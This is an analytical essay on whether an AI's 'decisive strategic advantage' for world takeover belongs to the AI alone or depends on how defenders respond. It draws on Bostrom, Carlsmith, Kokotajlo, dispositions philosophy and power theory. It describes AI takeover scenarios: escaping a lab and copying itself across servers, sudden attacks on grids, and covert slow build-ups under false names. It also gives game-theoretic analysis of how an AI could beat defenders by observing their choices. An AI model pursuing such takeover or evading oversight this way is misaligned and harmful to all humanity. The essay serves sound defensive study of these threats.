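# Decisive strategic advantage and the responses of defenders

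## What a decisive strategic advantage is and why its date matters

A decisive strategic advantage is a position of strength from which its holder could take over the world. The term comes from research on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, where people mostly worry that the holder will be an AI so much more capable than everyone around it that nobody can stop it any more. An AI takeover would occur if one or more such systems gained lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. The defenders are everyone who could resist a takeover, including governments, AI laboratories, other firms, the public, and the AI systems that work for any of them.

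Even a good test of an AI's abilities may not settle whether it has a decisive strategic advantage. To take over the world, the AI would have to get past the defenders, and what they would do is not obviously a fact about the AI. This matters most for dates. If the AI's own strength settles the question, humanity could lose control without any visible event, at the moment that strength became sufficient. If the defenders' conduct also matters, the date is much harder to fix.

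### From a lead to a singleton

An agent has a decisive strategic advantage when it has "a level of technological and other advantages" that is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and later work, including *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, still starts from his definition. Joe Carlsmith quotes it in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

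The definition is about what the holder could do, so an agent could have the advantage for years without using it. The topic entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps even safety from every present and future attack. A state with a large nuclear arsenal can wreck most of the world and still be unable to rule it.

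Katja Grace (2014) writes in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary for an online reading group, that Bostrom opens a chapter of his book by asking whether a single AI project will get to "dictate the future". In his account, one project must first pull ahead of the others. If its lead in capability grows large enough, it has a decisive strategic advantage, which it may then use to make itself the only power that matters.

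How wide the gap grows depends largely on the speed of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Grace reports that in Bostrom's historical examples the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The importance of such a lead depends on how much progress happens in that time. Suppose, for illustration, that a project's capability doubles after eight months, then again after four, then after two, one, a half and a quarter, and that a rival follows the same path one month behind. At eight months the leader has just doubled its capability and the rival has very nearly done so, so the lag hardly matters. Less than eight months later the leader is at 64 times its starting level, while the rival has not yet reached 16 times. This is why Bostrom thinks a project could end up far superior even to a competitor whose own takeoff had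 already begun. He says the gap also depends on how quickly ideas spread, whether governments regulate the winner or seize its gains, and how easy it is for a leader to stay ahead.

The last link is what Bostrom calls a singleton. He had introduced the word years before the book, and *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify. A singleton need not look like a government. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent one (far beyond human thinking in virtually every field) that enforces a few background conditions and is otherwise almost undetectable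 to the people who live under it.

An agency with a decisive technological lead could form a singleton by keeping everyone else from catching up, especially in the technologies its security depends on. Bostrom adds that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever, and this possibility is much of the reason people care who gets the advantage. But an agency with the advantage might not form a singleton, because it could hesitate or have scruples. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be more likely than a human group to form one.

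Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's summary, doubted an early step in the chain because new technologies usually spread. A small group with a head start still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it normally sells or leases what it has, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he called conceivable but unlikely.

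A commenter in the same discussion, diegocaleiro, thought the requirement too strict, because a project need not match half the world economy if it can overpower the armies of the northern hemisphere or steal faster than the economy grows. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold jump would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output (ten trillion dollars, if one simply multiplies the budget), and that a 1,000-fold jump would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought others were much more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to steal theirs without serious repercussions. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, so the two differ mainly over how likely such a change is.

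### Who can have the advantage

Bostrom's definition doesn't specify what kind of agent holds the advantage, but in current writing on geopolitics it is often a state. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) traces this use to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and to *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make older militaries hopelessly outclassed within years, and the advantage to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The idea behind both is that once a lead passes some threshold, rivals can no longer close it and the leader can keep it indefinitely.

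It is unclear whether such a threshold exists. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that those who want a state to race for advanced AI seem to imagine some capability level N that beats anyone at level N−1 or below. Progress may be smoother, with no single step conferring the advantage. The size of the lead would then matter, so a state at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. A lead that large is hard to keep if well-resourced rivals can steal the leader's model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI) and know how to use and improve them.

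A company could also hold a decisive strategic advantage, but it is easy to mistake the strength of a company's technology for the strength of an agent. Grace observes that all the copies of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity without the AI having any strategic advantage. If the company sells its system to thousands of customers and each copy pursues its customer's aims, no single agent has gained the power to dominate anybody. She thinks technological developments usually turn out this way.

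The holder of the advantage considered here is an AI that acts on its own account, against the wishes of the people who built it. The debate about states is relevant where the same reasoning applies, such as on how large a lead must be and how long it can last. It is much less relevant where the argument depends on what governments want.

The holder could also be several AIs. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith takes a decisive strategic advantage to be, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans if one tries, and he sorts cases by which AIs would have to act. One AI may be able to take over without help from any other, which he calls a unilateral advantage. Or several AIs may be able to take over together, provided they can in fact coordinate. He also includes cases where AIs take over without coordinating. For example, one AI might escape from a laboratory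 and copy itself across server farms in one country, and a second, unaware of the first, might do the same elsewhere. If enough of this happens faster than people can contain it, humans lose power even though no AI set out on a joint takeover. Carlsmith divides these uncoordinated cases by the length of time over which the AIs act, because a longer period gives humans more chance to deal with one escape before the next. The single AI is the standard case in the literature, and the argument about dates is easiest to state for it.

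### Why the date matters

Before an AI has a decisive strategic advantage, people have some protection even from an AI that wants to take over, because the attempt would probably fail. Afterwards they depend on its not wanting to. That is why Carlsmith finds the concept useful: it picks out the first time at which avoiding disaster rests on the AI's motives. (He treats the single dominant AI as the extreme case of what he calls vulnerability conditions, in which safety rests on AIs not choosing to seek power, on active efforts to restrict their options, or on both.)

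The advantage also changes what the AI has to weigh. An AI considering a takeover would normally have to ask how bad failure would be, and whether it minds the lying or violence involved. Carlsmith points out that both concerns shrink if the AI can take over very easily and by many different routes. Failure is then too unlikely to matter much, and if the AI objects to one route, it can probably find another that it doesn't mind. It only needs to prefer, on balance, having the world to not having it. Carlsmith says that requiring many easy routes is a somewhat stronger condition than Bostrom's, since an agent could have enough power to win but only one way of doing so.

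None of this has to be visible from outside. *Superintelligence 8*, a later instalment of the reading group, summarises the takeover scenario in Bostrom's book. The scenario includes a stage of "overt implementation", when the AI openly carries out its plan and perhaps kills the humans at the outset to remove opposition. Most people, asked for the date of an AI takeover, would probably name the day that stage begins.

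Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that the date that matters is the point of no return, the day people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, rather than the day of takeover. He made the distinction because people were using forecasts of AI progress to plan their careers. A plan that takes ten years to have an effect is useless if the last chance to change anything comes after five, even if AI takes visible control only after fifteen.

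Kokotajlo gives three examples of how the point of no return could come early. In the first, a superhuman AI is still locked in its laboratory, but nobody knows how to make it safe, competitors are about to build their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. He considers the outcome already settled, though conquest may still take years. In the second, many weaker AIs have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow their development or keep them out of positions of power. In the third, AI that is good at little except persuasion has so damaged public reasoning in the places that matter that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Only the first example involves anything close to an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, so on Kokotajlo's account the point of no return could arrive before any AI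 was able to take over.

Kokotajlo's follow-up, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, ties the point of no return more closely to particular AI systems. It could be the day an AI builds swarms of microscopic robots, but he thinks it will probably be much earlier, such as the day someone deploys the AI or it finishes training. He also thinks it is reasonably likely to come before world economic output starts growing noticeably faster, in which case growth figures would come too late to serve as a warning. He allows that influence may be lost gradually over several years, and some of his readers doubt that there is a single date.

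Kokotajlo defines the point of no return by what one group of people can still achieve. It is simpler to define it for all defenders at once, as the time after which nothing they could still do would prevent the loss of control. With that definition, one can connect it to Bostrom's concept by a short argument:

1. At some time an AI acquires a decisive strategic advantage.
2. From then on, it would succeed if it tried to take over.
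3. So nothing that defenders do afterwards matters.
4. So humanity loses control at that time, even if the AI waits.

The first two steps are close to Carlsmith's version of the usual case that people must get AI alignment right on the "first critical try". But he concludes only that, from then on, the AI must be one that does not choose to take over. The argument above leads to the stronger conclusion that people have already lost control, whatever the AI later chooses.

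A chess player can be lost thirty moves before checkmate, when the opponent can force a win against any reply. An expert looking at the board will say that the game was decided at that point. If a decisive strategic advantage works the same way, the outcome is settled before the takeover becomes visible.

The objection to the argument is that people who assert step 1 treat the advantage as a property of the AI alone, like its speed or memory, when it may also depend on the defenders. If they go on to step 3, they have already assumed what those defenders would do.

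## Whether the advantage belongs to the AI or to its relation with defenders

Philosophers call a property intrinsic when a thing has it purely because of what that thing is like, and relational (or extrinsic) when it depends on how the thing relates to something else. A key's shape is intrinsic, but its power to open a certain front door is relational, because the key loses that power if the owner of the house fits a new lock, even though the key itself has not changed.

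A decisive strategic advantage might belong to the AI alone, as a key's shape belongs to the key, or it might also depend on defenders, as a key's power to open a door depends on the lock. The argument that humanity loses control on the day an AI could first succeed in taking over is easiest to believe if the advantage belongs to the AI alone. Someone who examined the AI closely enough could then find the advantage, and gaining it would be an event in the AI's own history, like the end of its training. If the advantage also depends on defenders, an AI could gain or lose it while its weights sit unchanged on a disk, because a government had let its cyber defences decay or had improved them.

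### The dispute about the key

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker pointed out in 1980 that his front-door key could lose its disposition to open the door merely because someone replaced the lock. A disposition is a tendency to behave a certain way in certain circumstances, as a fragile glass tends to break when struck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers have assumed that all dispositions are intrinsic. David Lewis took this to mean that two things have the same dispositions if they are exactly alike in themselves and the same laws of nature govern both. Shoemaker's key looks like a counterexample, because replacing the lock doesn't change the key itself.

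George Molnar redescribed the key's power as a disposition to open locks of a certain type, which the key keeps whatever happens to the door. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that this reply fails, and that extrinsic dispositions are common anyway. Her examples include weight, visibility and vulnerability. An astronaut weighs less on the moon without having changed, and a town becomes less vulnerable when an ally puts troops on the hills around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports her view. Park (2017) rejects it in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, partly because of the intuition that an object would keep its dispositions if nothing else existed.

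One doesn't need to settle this to think about AI. Bostrom's definition is about dominating the actual world, so even if Molnar is right, and an AI has an intrinsic disposition to defeat defenders of a certain type, someone still has to find out whether the actual defenders are of that type.

A better argument for the intrinsic view starts from a glass wrapped in packing material. The glass won't break if someone knocks it, but most people would still call it fragile and say that the packing stops the fragility from showing. Perhaps strong defenders are like the packing, and stop the AI from taking over without removing its power to do so.

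Defenders are part of the world that the AI would have to dominate, so we can't set them aside the way we set aside packing when we call a packed object fragile. "Fragile" means roughly "would break if struck under standard conditions", and those conditions don't include packing. To say that an AI has a decisive strategic advantage in the same sense, we would need standard conditions in which defenders are absent or do nothing. A fairly ordinary army could take over the world under those conditions.

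In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis credits C. B. Martin with an observation that fits the case better: dispositions can come in pairs, where two things are each disposed to respond to the other and produce the result together. A takeover attempt would be like this, because its outcome would come from both the AI's plans and the defenders' ways of reacting.

### Power as a stock and power as a relation

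Political scientists have had much the same dispute about the power of people and states. One tradition treats power as something a state owns and can accumulate, such as territory, money and weapons. The other treats power as a relation between those who have it and those subject to it.

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the relational view its standard form in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right. They do, but they would have done so anyway, and anyone who claimed power over them for this would seem mad. By contrast, a policeman who sends traffic left or right at a junction, when most of it would have gone straight on, does have power over the drivers.

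A full description of someone's power, for Dahl, has several parts. The base is whatever A can draw on, such as a president's right to veto bills or hand out jobs. The means are what A does with the base, such as threatening the veto. The scope is the range of things A can get B to do. The amount is a difference between two probabilities:

$M = p_1 - p_2$

Here $p_1$ is the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and $p_2$ the probability that B does it if A does not. Dahl's example is a student who has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so Dahl's power over the student's holiday reading is 0.98.

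Dahl calls the base of power inert. He allows that research on bases is useful, but comparing two actors' bases shows their relative power only to the extent that it lets us infer how others would respond. If the act is a takeover attempt and the result is a lasting loss of human control, his measure requires the probability of that loss given an attempt. Nobody can work out that probability from a description of the AI alone, because it also requires assumptions about the people and systems opposing the AI.

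Dahl's concept of power does not perfectly fit an AI's advantage over defenders, because he limited it to relations between people and to what one person gets another to do. An AI that killed everyone would not be getting anyone to do anything. The concept suits threats, bribes and persuasion better than plain force, though the result of force also depends on both sides.

David Baldwin's 1979 paper *Power Analysis and World Politics* used the relational view to explain why predictions about power so often fail. The United States, supposedly the greatest power in the world, had just lost in Vietnam to an opponent with far fewer resources. Baldwin calls such cases the paradox of unrealized power. He preferred to explain them by saying that analysts had misjudged what the resources were good for, rather than by the common explanation that the strong side lacked the skill or the will to use them.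 He compared the loser to a card player who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Nuclear-armed bombers may help a state deter a nuclear attack but be no use for rescuing a captured ship at short notice. A resource can even do harm in the wrong setting. For example, a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be sure to lose.

Baldwin objects that analysts can defend any estimate of power, however bad, by appealing to skill and will. An analyst who thought that smog and two-headed goats were sources of power could blame poor leadership when a country that had plenty of both lost a world war. Baldwin would count skill as one more resource and ask what all the resources together could achieve against a given opponent.

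Baldwin makes the same point against Klaus Knorr, who distinguished the power a state has available from the power it exercises, and considered the other side's perceptions and values only when explaining how the first becomes the second. Baldwin thinks analysts need to consider them earlier, when judging how much power is available. A threat to beat someone up works on a coward and fails on a masochist, so an analyst who doesn't know which of them is being threatened can't say how much power the threat gives, even potentially.

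Ray Cline, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence, went furthest towards treating power as a stock. He added scores for a country's population and territory, economy and military, then multiplied the sum by a score for strategy and will. The United States scored 35 and the Soviet Union 67.5. Baldwin objects that the scores hardly depend on who is trying to get whom to do what. The same objection applies to a claim that an AI is "strong enough to take over" if the claim doesn't describe the opposition.

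However, there is a serious reason to doubt that Baldwin's lesson applies to AI. Much of his case rests on what he calls fungibility, or how easily a resource good for one purpose can serve another. Money is highly fungible, while the means to deter a nuclear attack are not. He recommends assuming that political resources are specific to situations until evidence shows otherwise. Someone impressed by advanced AI could reply that general intelligence is the exception. The same system might write software, negotiate and design weapons, and could switch between them when one approach failed, so its advantage would not be tied to one kind of situation.

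If that is right, the details of the opposition matter less than they did in Vietnam, but they still matter. What an AI's advantage can achieve depends partly on the defenders, just as what a sum of money can buy depends on prices that its holder doesn't set alone.

### What a capability test measures

In AI safety, the closest equivalent to an inventory of resources is a capability test, which measures what an AI can do on a specified task under specified conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, runs some of its tests on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the model tries to break into.

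When a model is tested on a cyber range with no active defenders, nobody notices an odd login or disconnects a machine, so the model can act conspicuously without being stopped. If it gets all the way through, the testers have learned that it can find the weaknesses in that network and chain them together. For a real network that nobody is watching, this may be most of what one needs to know. But the test doesn't show whether the same model would get through with a competent security team at work. The testers could add such a team, but the result would then be about that team and might not hold for another.

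Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related distinction in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* between an AI's capability and its power, which is roughly its ability to change the world around it. They argue that people can try to prevent an AI's growing capability from turning into power. A system that designs brilliant attacks but has no network access has a lot of capability and little power.

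The distinction is right, but the separation may not hold. A capable enough AI might get the missing access for itself, for instance by deceiving an employee or finding a flaw in the software that confines it. Its success would again depend on the employee and the software as well as on the AI.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar separation in their list of six factors that affect whether AI does more to threaten society or to protect it. One factor is "raw capability potential", the abilities a system has independently of any external safeguards. Safeguards and the social and technical setting are separate factors. This is a sensible way to organise research, and it shows why a high score on raw capability cannot by itself amount to a decisive strategic advantage, since the score deliberately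 leaves out some of the obstacles an attempt would have to overcome.

### Whether a technology favours attack by itself

A similar question comes up about whole technologies. The blog The Course Correct, drawing on nearly fifty years of writing about conventional and nuclear war, argues that a technology has no single balance between offence and defence. People often assume one when they say that biology currently favours attackers, or that some new tool will make cyberspace favour defenders.

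The offence-defence balance can be defined as the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's costs of protecting its interests against that attack. In an example with invented countries, a country on the plains wants half the territory of a mountainous neighbour. The attack would cost three times as much as the defence, a ratio of 3:1. If the attacker wants the whole territory, the ratio falls to 1:1, because the neighbour has too few people to guard all of it. Against a third country with a long, exposed coast, the ratio is 1:2, so attacking costs half as much as defending. The ratio changes with the attacker's aim and opponent, even though the attacker is the same country in all three cases.

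The balance also depends on who attacks. Suppose the mountain country could attack the plains for a sixth of what the plains country would have to spend on defence. Multiplying this 1:6 ratio by the 3:1 ratio for an attack by the plains country gives 1:2, so the balance between the two countries favours attack overall. Each then has some reason to strike first, even though an attack would be expensive for the plains country.

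A purely defensive measure can help an attacker. In the blog's example, the plains country builds impenetrable walls along its borders. The coastal country has biological weapons that it has never used because the disease might spread back to its own people. The walls make that less likely, so the coastal country can use the weapons at less risk to its own people.

Corsi and colleagues agree that a potential for offence or defence is not an intrinsic characteristic of AI technology, and add that one system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. They also write that offensive uses of AI can often have "intrinsic advantages", because an attacker can exploit a weakness that already exists, while a defender has to protect many systems at once and coordinate the people who run them. The two claims are consistent, since these advantages depend on the situations attackers and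 defenders are usually in. They could therefore be very widespread without belonging to the technology alone.

Such a regularity would be bad for defenders. A burglar with a skeleton key that opens nearly every lock in a building doesn't need to find out which lock is on which door. The burglar's advantage still depends on how the doors are secured, because the key would fail against a bolt, but that doesn't help residents who have no bolts.

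### Relative to what?

Someone who calls a decisive strategic advantage relative could mean three different things, and only one of them threatens the argument about dates.

Calling the advantage relative could mean that it depends on how strong the rivals are. Katzke and Futerman (2024) mainly mean this when they write in *The Manhattan Trap* that "Advantage is necessarily relative". They discuss whether superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage over others. If it improved a state's forces only gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep up. For the advantage to be decisive, the improvement would have to be extremely fast or come in a jump.

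"Decisive strategic advantage" could also mean an advantage that depends on the defences already in place. Katzke and Futerman add that a superintelligence would have to undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. A state that was far ahead in everything else would still lack the advantage if its rival could destroy its cities in return.

The remaining possibility is that the advantage depends on what the defenders would do. Imagine two worlds with the same AI, the same armies and the same computers. In one, the operators of the data centres would cut the power within an hour of an attack. In the other, they would argue for a week, and by then it would be too late. If the AI would win only in the second world, the difference comes from how the operators would respond, because the rivals' strength and the defences in place are the same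 in both.

One can accept that the advantage depends on strength and existing defences but deny that it depends on what the defenders do. In chess, a player with a king and queen against a bare king can normally force a win. The win depends on what the opponent has, since it would usually disappear if the opponent had a queen too. But it doesn't depend on how the opponent plays, because there is a winning answer to every move. Someone who thinks an AI could be in this position can agree with Dahl and Baldwin that power is a relation and still say that nothing the defenders do would make any difference.

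The advantage depends on the defenders as well as the AI, which does not refute the argument about dates. But anyone who compares humanity to a chess player in a lost position has to show separately that the AI has an answer to everything the defenders could try.

The line between defences and conduct is also less clear outside chess. A missile in a silo deters an attacker only if the attacker believes that someone would launch it, so a nuclear deterrent consists partly of what people would do. The same is true of an emergency switch, since its operator might be too frightened to use it or might have been bribed not to. People who list the defences in place have usually made some assumptions about conduct without noticing.

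Katzke and Futerman point out that if states saw early on that a rival's project would lead to a decisive advantage, they could use force or coercion to stop it before it got there. Someone who denies that defenders' conduct matters can accept this, because their claim is only about what defenders do once the AI has the advantage.

### A relational fact is still a fact

Even if the advantage depends on the defenders, there can still be a fact about whether an AI has it, and that fact need not depend on one's point of view. Whether a key opens a lock depends on both the key and the lock, but it is still a plain fact, and people who haven't tried the key can be wrong about it.

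A relational claim needs both sides of the relation to be clear. When someone says that arsenic is poisonous, they normally mean poisonous to humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "poisonous" refers to different dispositions depending on whether people are talking about humans, dogs or birds. Once the species is clear, whether a substance is poisonous is not a matter of opinion. Similarly, "this AI has a decisive strategic advantage" is incomplete until we know which defenders it is about and what they might do. Two people who seem to disagree about an AI may have different defenders or different responses in mind.

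Defenders are harder to study than locks. Their response to an emergency that has never happened may be partly a matter of chance, in which case the fact about the AI is its probability of success, much like Dahl's measure of power. Defenders can also react to the claim itself. If a respected institute announced that a certain AI could take over the world, governments might respond in ways that made the announcement false within days. That would be a real change in the AI's position, just as fitting a new lock changes what the key can do.

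The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which someone strikes it. On this view, fragility comes in degrees, and a glass can be fragile even if it would survive in a few odd cases. Similarly, one could say that an AI has a decisive strategic advantage if its attempt would succeed in a large enough share of the possible cases. Critics of Manley and Wasserman reply that it is extremely hard to say how to count the cases or how much weight to give each. For the AI, the cases differ in what the defenders do, so one would have to decide which of their responses to include and whether an unlikely response should count as much as a likely one.

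## Which responses the advantage has to beat

Whether an AI would win "whatever people did" can depend on which responses we count. If we count every conceivable response, nobody ever has the advantage, because some response would always have worked. For example, people could have never built the AI, or they could by luck type the one command that shuts it down.

The opposite option is to count only the response that defenders actually make. Then, leaving luck aside, everyone who wins had the advantage. A burglar who robs a bank because both guards happen to be asleep would have had a decisive advantage over the bank. Having the advantage would mean little more than winning, so we couldn't use it to predict or explain a win. Bostrom's concept also has to cover an AI that never tries, and this option gives no answer there, since defenders have no attempt to respond to.

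A useful concept needs a set of responses in between. The natural choice is the feasible responses, those that defenders have the means, information and organisation to carry out in time, whether or not they are likely to do so.

The set of responses also has to be tied to a date, because the options available to defenders change. In March, for example, a government might still be able to stop a dangerous project by seizing one building, but by June the AI might have copied itself to forty countries, and seizing the building would achieve nothing. The blogger pimpale notes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that the sites where companies develop advanced AI are quite vulnerable to cyber and physical attack, so for now rivals do have responses like seizing the building. Anything defenders did before the chosen date counts as part of the world the AI faces, like the size of existing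 armies, rather than as a response. "Never build the AI" is therefore not an available response once the AI exists.

### Three readings

Even after we fix the set of responses and the date, "the AI would beat any feasible response" can mean different things. Let $R_t$ be the set of feasible responses at time $t$, let $A$ be the set of plans open to the AI, and let $s(a,r)$ be the probability that plan $a$ leads to a takeover if defenders make response $r$. Kokotajlo allows, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), that someone with a decisive strategic advantage might try to take over and fail through bad luck, so requiring certain success would be too strict. We use a threshold of 0.8 here, though the exact number is arbitrary.

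The AI has an advantage against every response if it has one plan that succeeds with high probability whichever feasible response defenders make:

$\exists a \in A \;\; \forall r \in R_t : \; s(a,r) \geq 0.8$

Swapping the two quantifiers gives a weaker condition. The AI has an answer to each response if, for every feasible response, it has some plan that beats it:

$\forall r \in R_t \;\; \exists a \in A : \; s(a,r) \geq 0.8$

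In rock-paper-scissors, every throw loses to another, but no throw beats all the others. Knowing which throw beats each one guarantees a win if you see your opponent's throw before choosing yours, but otherwise doesn't help.

The remaining reading takes account of how likely each response is. If $w_t(r)$ is the probability that defenders make response $r$, the AI has an advantage against the likely responses when one plan does well enough on average:

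$\exists a \in A : \; \sum_{r \in R_t} w_t(r)\, s(a,r) \geq 0.8$

The distinction between the two unweighted readings comes from game theory. In *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, Aumann (1961) described two senses in which a group of players can secure a payoff. A group is alpha-effective for a payoff if it has a strategy that secures the payoff whatever the other players do. It is beta-effective if the others can't prevent it from getting the payoff, although the strategy it needs may depend on theirs. Aumann gave an example in which two players acting together are beta-effective but not alpha-effective against a third.

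Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, applied the stronger notion to sets of outcomes instead of payoffs, and logicians still use it. In *Beyond Ability* (2026), a group can enforce a set of outcomes if it has a joint strategy that guarantees one of them regardless of how everyone else acts. If the group is a single AI and the outcomes are those in which humans permanently lose control, the ability to enforce them is an advantage against every response. The logicians require certainty, however, while a probability of 0.8 is enough here.

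A plan can include instructions for reacting to what happens. A chess player with a forced win has a single plan that covers every reply, because the player sees each reply before making the next move. Likewise, an AI that could always see what defenders were doing and change course in time would have an advantage against every response.

An AI with an advantage against every response also satisfies the two weaker readings, since the same plan works for both. On this strong reading, two rivals can't both have the advantage, because each is one of the defenders the other has to beat. If each had a plan with at least a 0.8 chance of world domination whatever the other did, both could go ahead, and their chances would add up to at least 1.6. That is impossible when only one of them can dominate the world. Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, states the general principle that one group's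 power to bring about an outcome is limited by everyone else's power to preclude it. On the weaker readings, two rivals can both have the advantage. For example, if each usually hesitates, each may be likely to win by striking first.

### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. An AI can either attack suddenly, disabling power grids, communications and military command within hours, or build up slowly, spending years acquiring money, computers and influence under false names. Defenders can make no organised response, audit data centres and company accounts for signs of a hidden build-up, or harden vital systems so that they keep working without the networks an attacker would use. The table gives the probability that the AI takes over.

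| The AI's plan | No organised response | Audits | Hardened vital systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden attack | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Slow build-up | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

No single plan gives the AI an advantage against every response. Hardening cuts the sudden attack's probability of success to 0.10, and audits cut the slow build-up's to 0.30, so no single plan guarantees more than 0.30. An AI that sees the response before it chooses a plan can build up slowly if defenders harden their systems and attack suddenly otherwise, which gives it a probability of success of at least 0.85.

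Now suppose defenders are rather complacent. The probability that they make no organised response is 0.80, that they audit 0.15, and that they harden 0.05. The sudden attack then succeeds with a probability of

$0.80 \times 0.98 + 0.15 \times 0.85 + 0.05 \times 0.10 \approx 0.92$

The slow build-up comes to about 0.81, so both plans pass and the AI has an advantage against the likely responses.

Then something frightens the public, perhaps a failed attack by another AI, and the probabilities become 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. The sudden attack now succeeds with a probability of about 0.43 and the slow build-up with 0.75. The AI has lost its advantage against the likely responses, although nobody has retrained it or taken away any of its computers. This can happen before defenders have hardened anything, because they only need to become more likely to do it in time.

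The change in public mood after the scare protects people only if the AI has to guess the response. If the AI can see the response before choosing, it still succeeds with a probability of about 0.88.

A higher chance of hardening does not always make people safer. If they were certain to harden and the AI knew it, the AI would build up slowly and succeed with a probability of 0.85, more than the 0.75 it could get when hardening was only the most likely response. Defenders gain from keeping the AI uncertain about which response they will choose, because hardening works well against the sudden attack and audits work well against the slow build-up.

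The results also depend on the 0.8 threshold. If we required 0.9 instead, the AI would no longer have an answer to each response, because its best reply to audits or hardening succeeds only 85% of the time. But with complacent defenders it would still have an advantage against the likely responses, where it would succeed 92% of the time. So neither of the weaker readings implies the other.

A more realistic version would let the probabilities depend on the plan. A slow build-up gives people years to notice something and start auditing, while a sudden attack may leave them with only what they had already prepared. The probabilities might therefore be much less favourable to the AI under the slow plan. The AI may also misjudge the probabilities, which does not change whether it has the advantage but can change what it does. If it overrates the chance of hardening, it may hold back when it would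 have won, and if it underrates that chance, it may attack and lose.

### Who sees whom first

The defenders might instead see the AI's plan. They can then harden against a sudden attack or audit against a slow build-up, which limits the AI's chance of success to at most 0.30. With the same table, that chance is at least 0.85 if the AI sees the defenders' response.

If neither side sees the other's choice, both can gain by choosing at random. An AI that attacks suddenly with a probability of about 0.42, and builds up slowly otherwise, succeeds with a probability of at least 0.53 whatever the defenders do. Defenders who audit with a probability of about 0.58, and harden otherwise, can limit the AI to the same 0.53. The two numbers match because of a theorem of John von Neumann's. Aumann points out that, by this theorem, his two kinds of effectiveness coincide in two-player games when players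 can randomise. So having an answer to each response is better for the AI than having one plan for everything only if it learns which response the defenders have actually chosen, rather than just the probability of each.

Defenders may find it hard to keep such choices secret. A national programme to harden the power grid needs a budget, contractors and probably a vote in parliament, and a capable AI might read the relevant emails anyway. But learning of the defenders' choice only helps the AI if it can still change its plan. If it has prepared for a sudden attack and discovers that the grid no longer depends on the network it meant to use, it is too late to start a slow build-up that had to begin five years earlier. If the AI can both learn of the choice and change plans in time, "wait and then choose" becomes a plan in its own right, with success probabilities of 0.98, 0.85 and 0.85, and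 the AI has an advantage against every response after all.

The AI's secrecy matters just as much. pimpale separates public capabilities, which their holder can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which others would neutralise if they knew about them. Nuclear weapons are a public capability of the United States. A drone swarm hidden by an AI laboratory is covert, because it is valuable only while the state doesn't know about it. A plan that relies on a covert capability might succeed against the likely responses, but it doesn't give an advantage against every response if defenders could find and disable that capability.

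Defenders may not be safe even if an AI's advantage doesn't hold against every response. In the example, no single response works against both plans, since audits and hardening each leave the AI with one plan that succeeds 85% of the time. *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017) includes a two-player game in which one player can't force the result into a certain set and the other can't keep it out. The defenders here are in the second player's position, and the outcome depends on what each side knows and chooses.

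### What makes a response feasible

The example allowed defenders to audit or to harden but not both. Suppose they could do both, and the combination worked at least as well against each plan as the better of the two measures alone. A sudden attack would then have at most a 0.10 probability of success, and a slow build-up at most 0.30. The AI would have no answer to the combined response, even if it saw that response in advance. Whether the AI has an answer to each response therefore depends on whether defenders can carry out both programmes, and they may not have enough engineers, for instance, to do so.

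Such means are the easiest part of feasibility to check, but defenders must still have them after an attack begins. For example, a plan to run hospitals on paper works only if the hospitals have already printed the forms.

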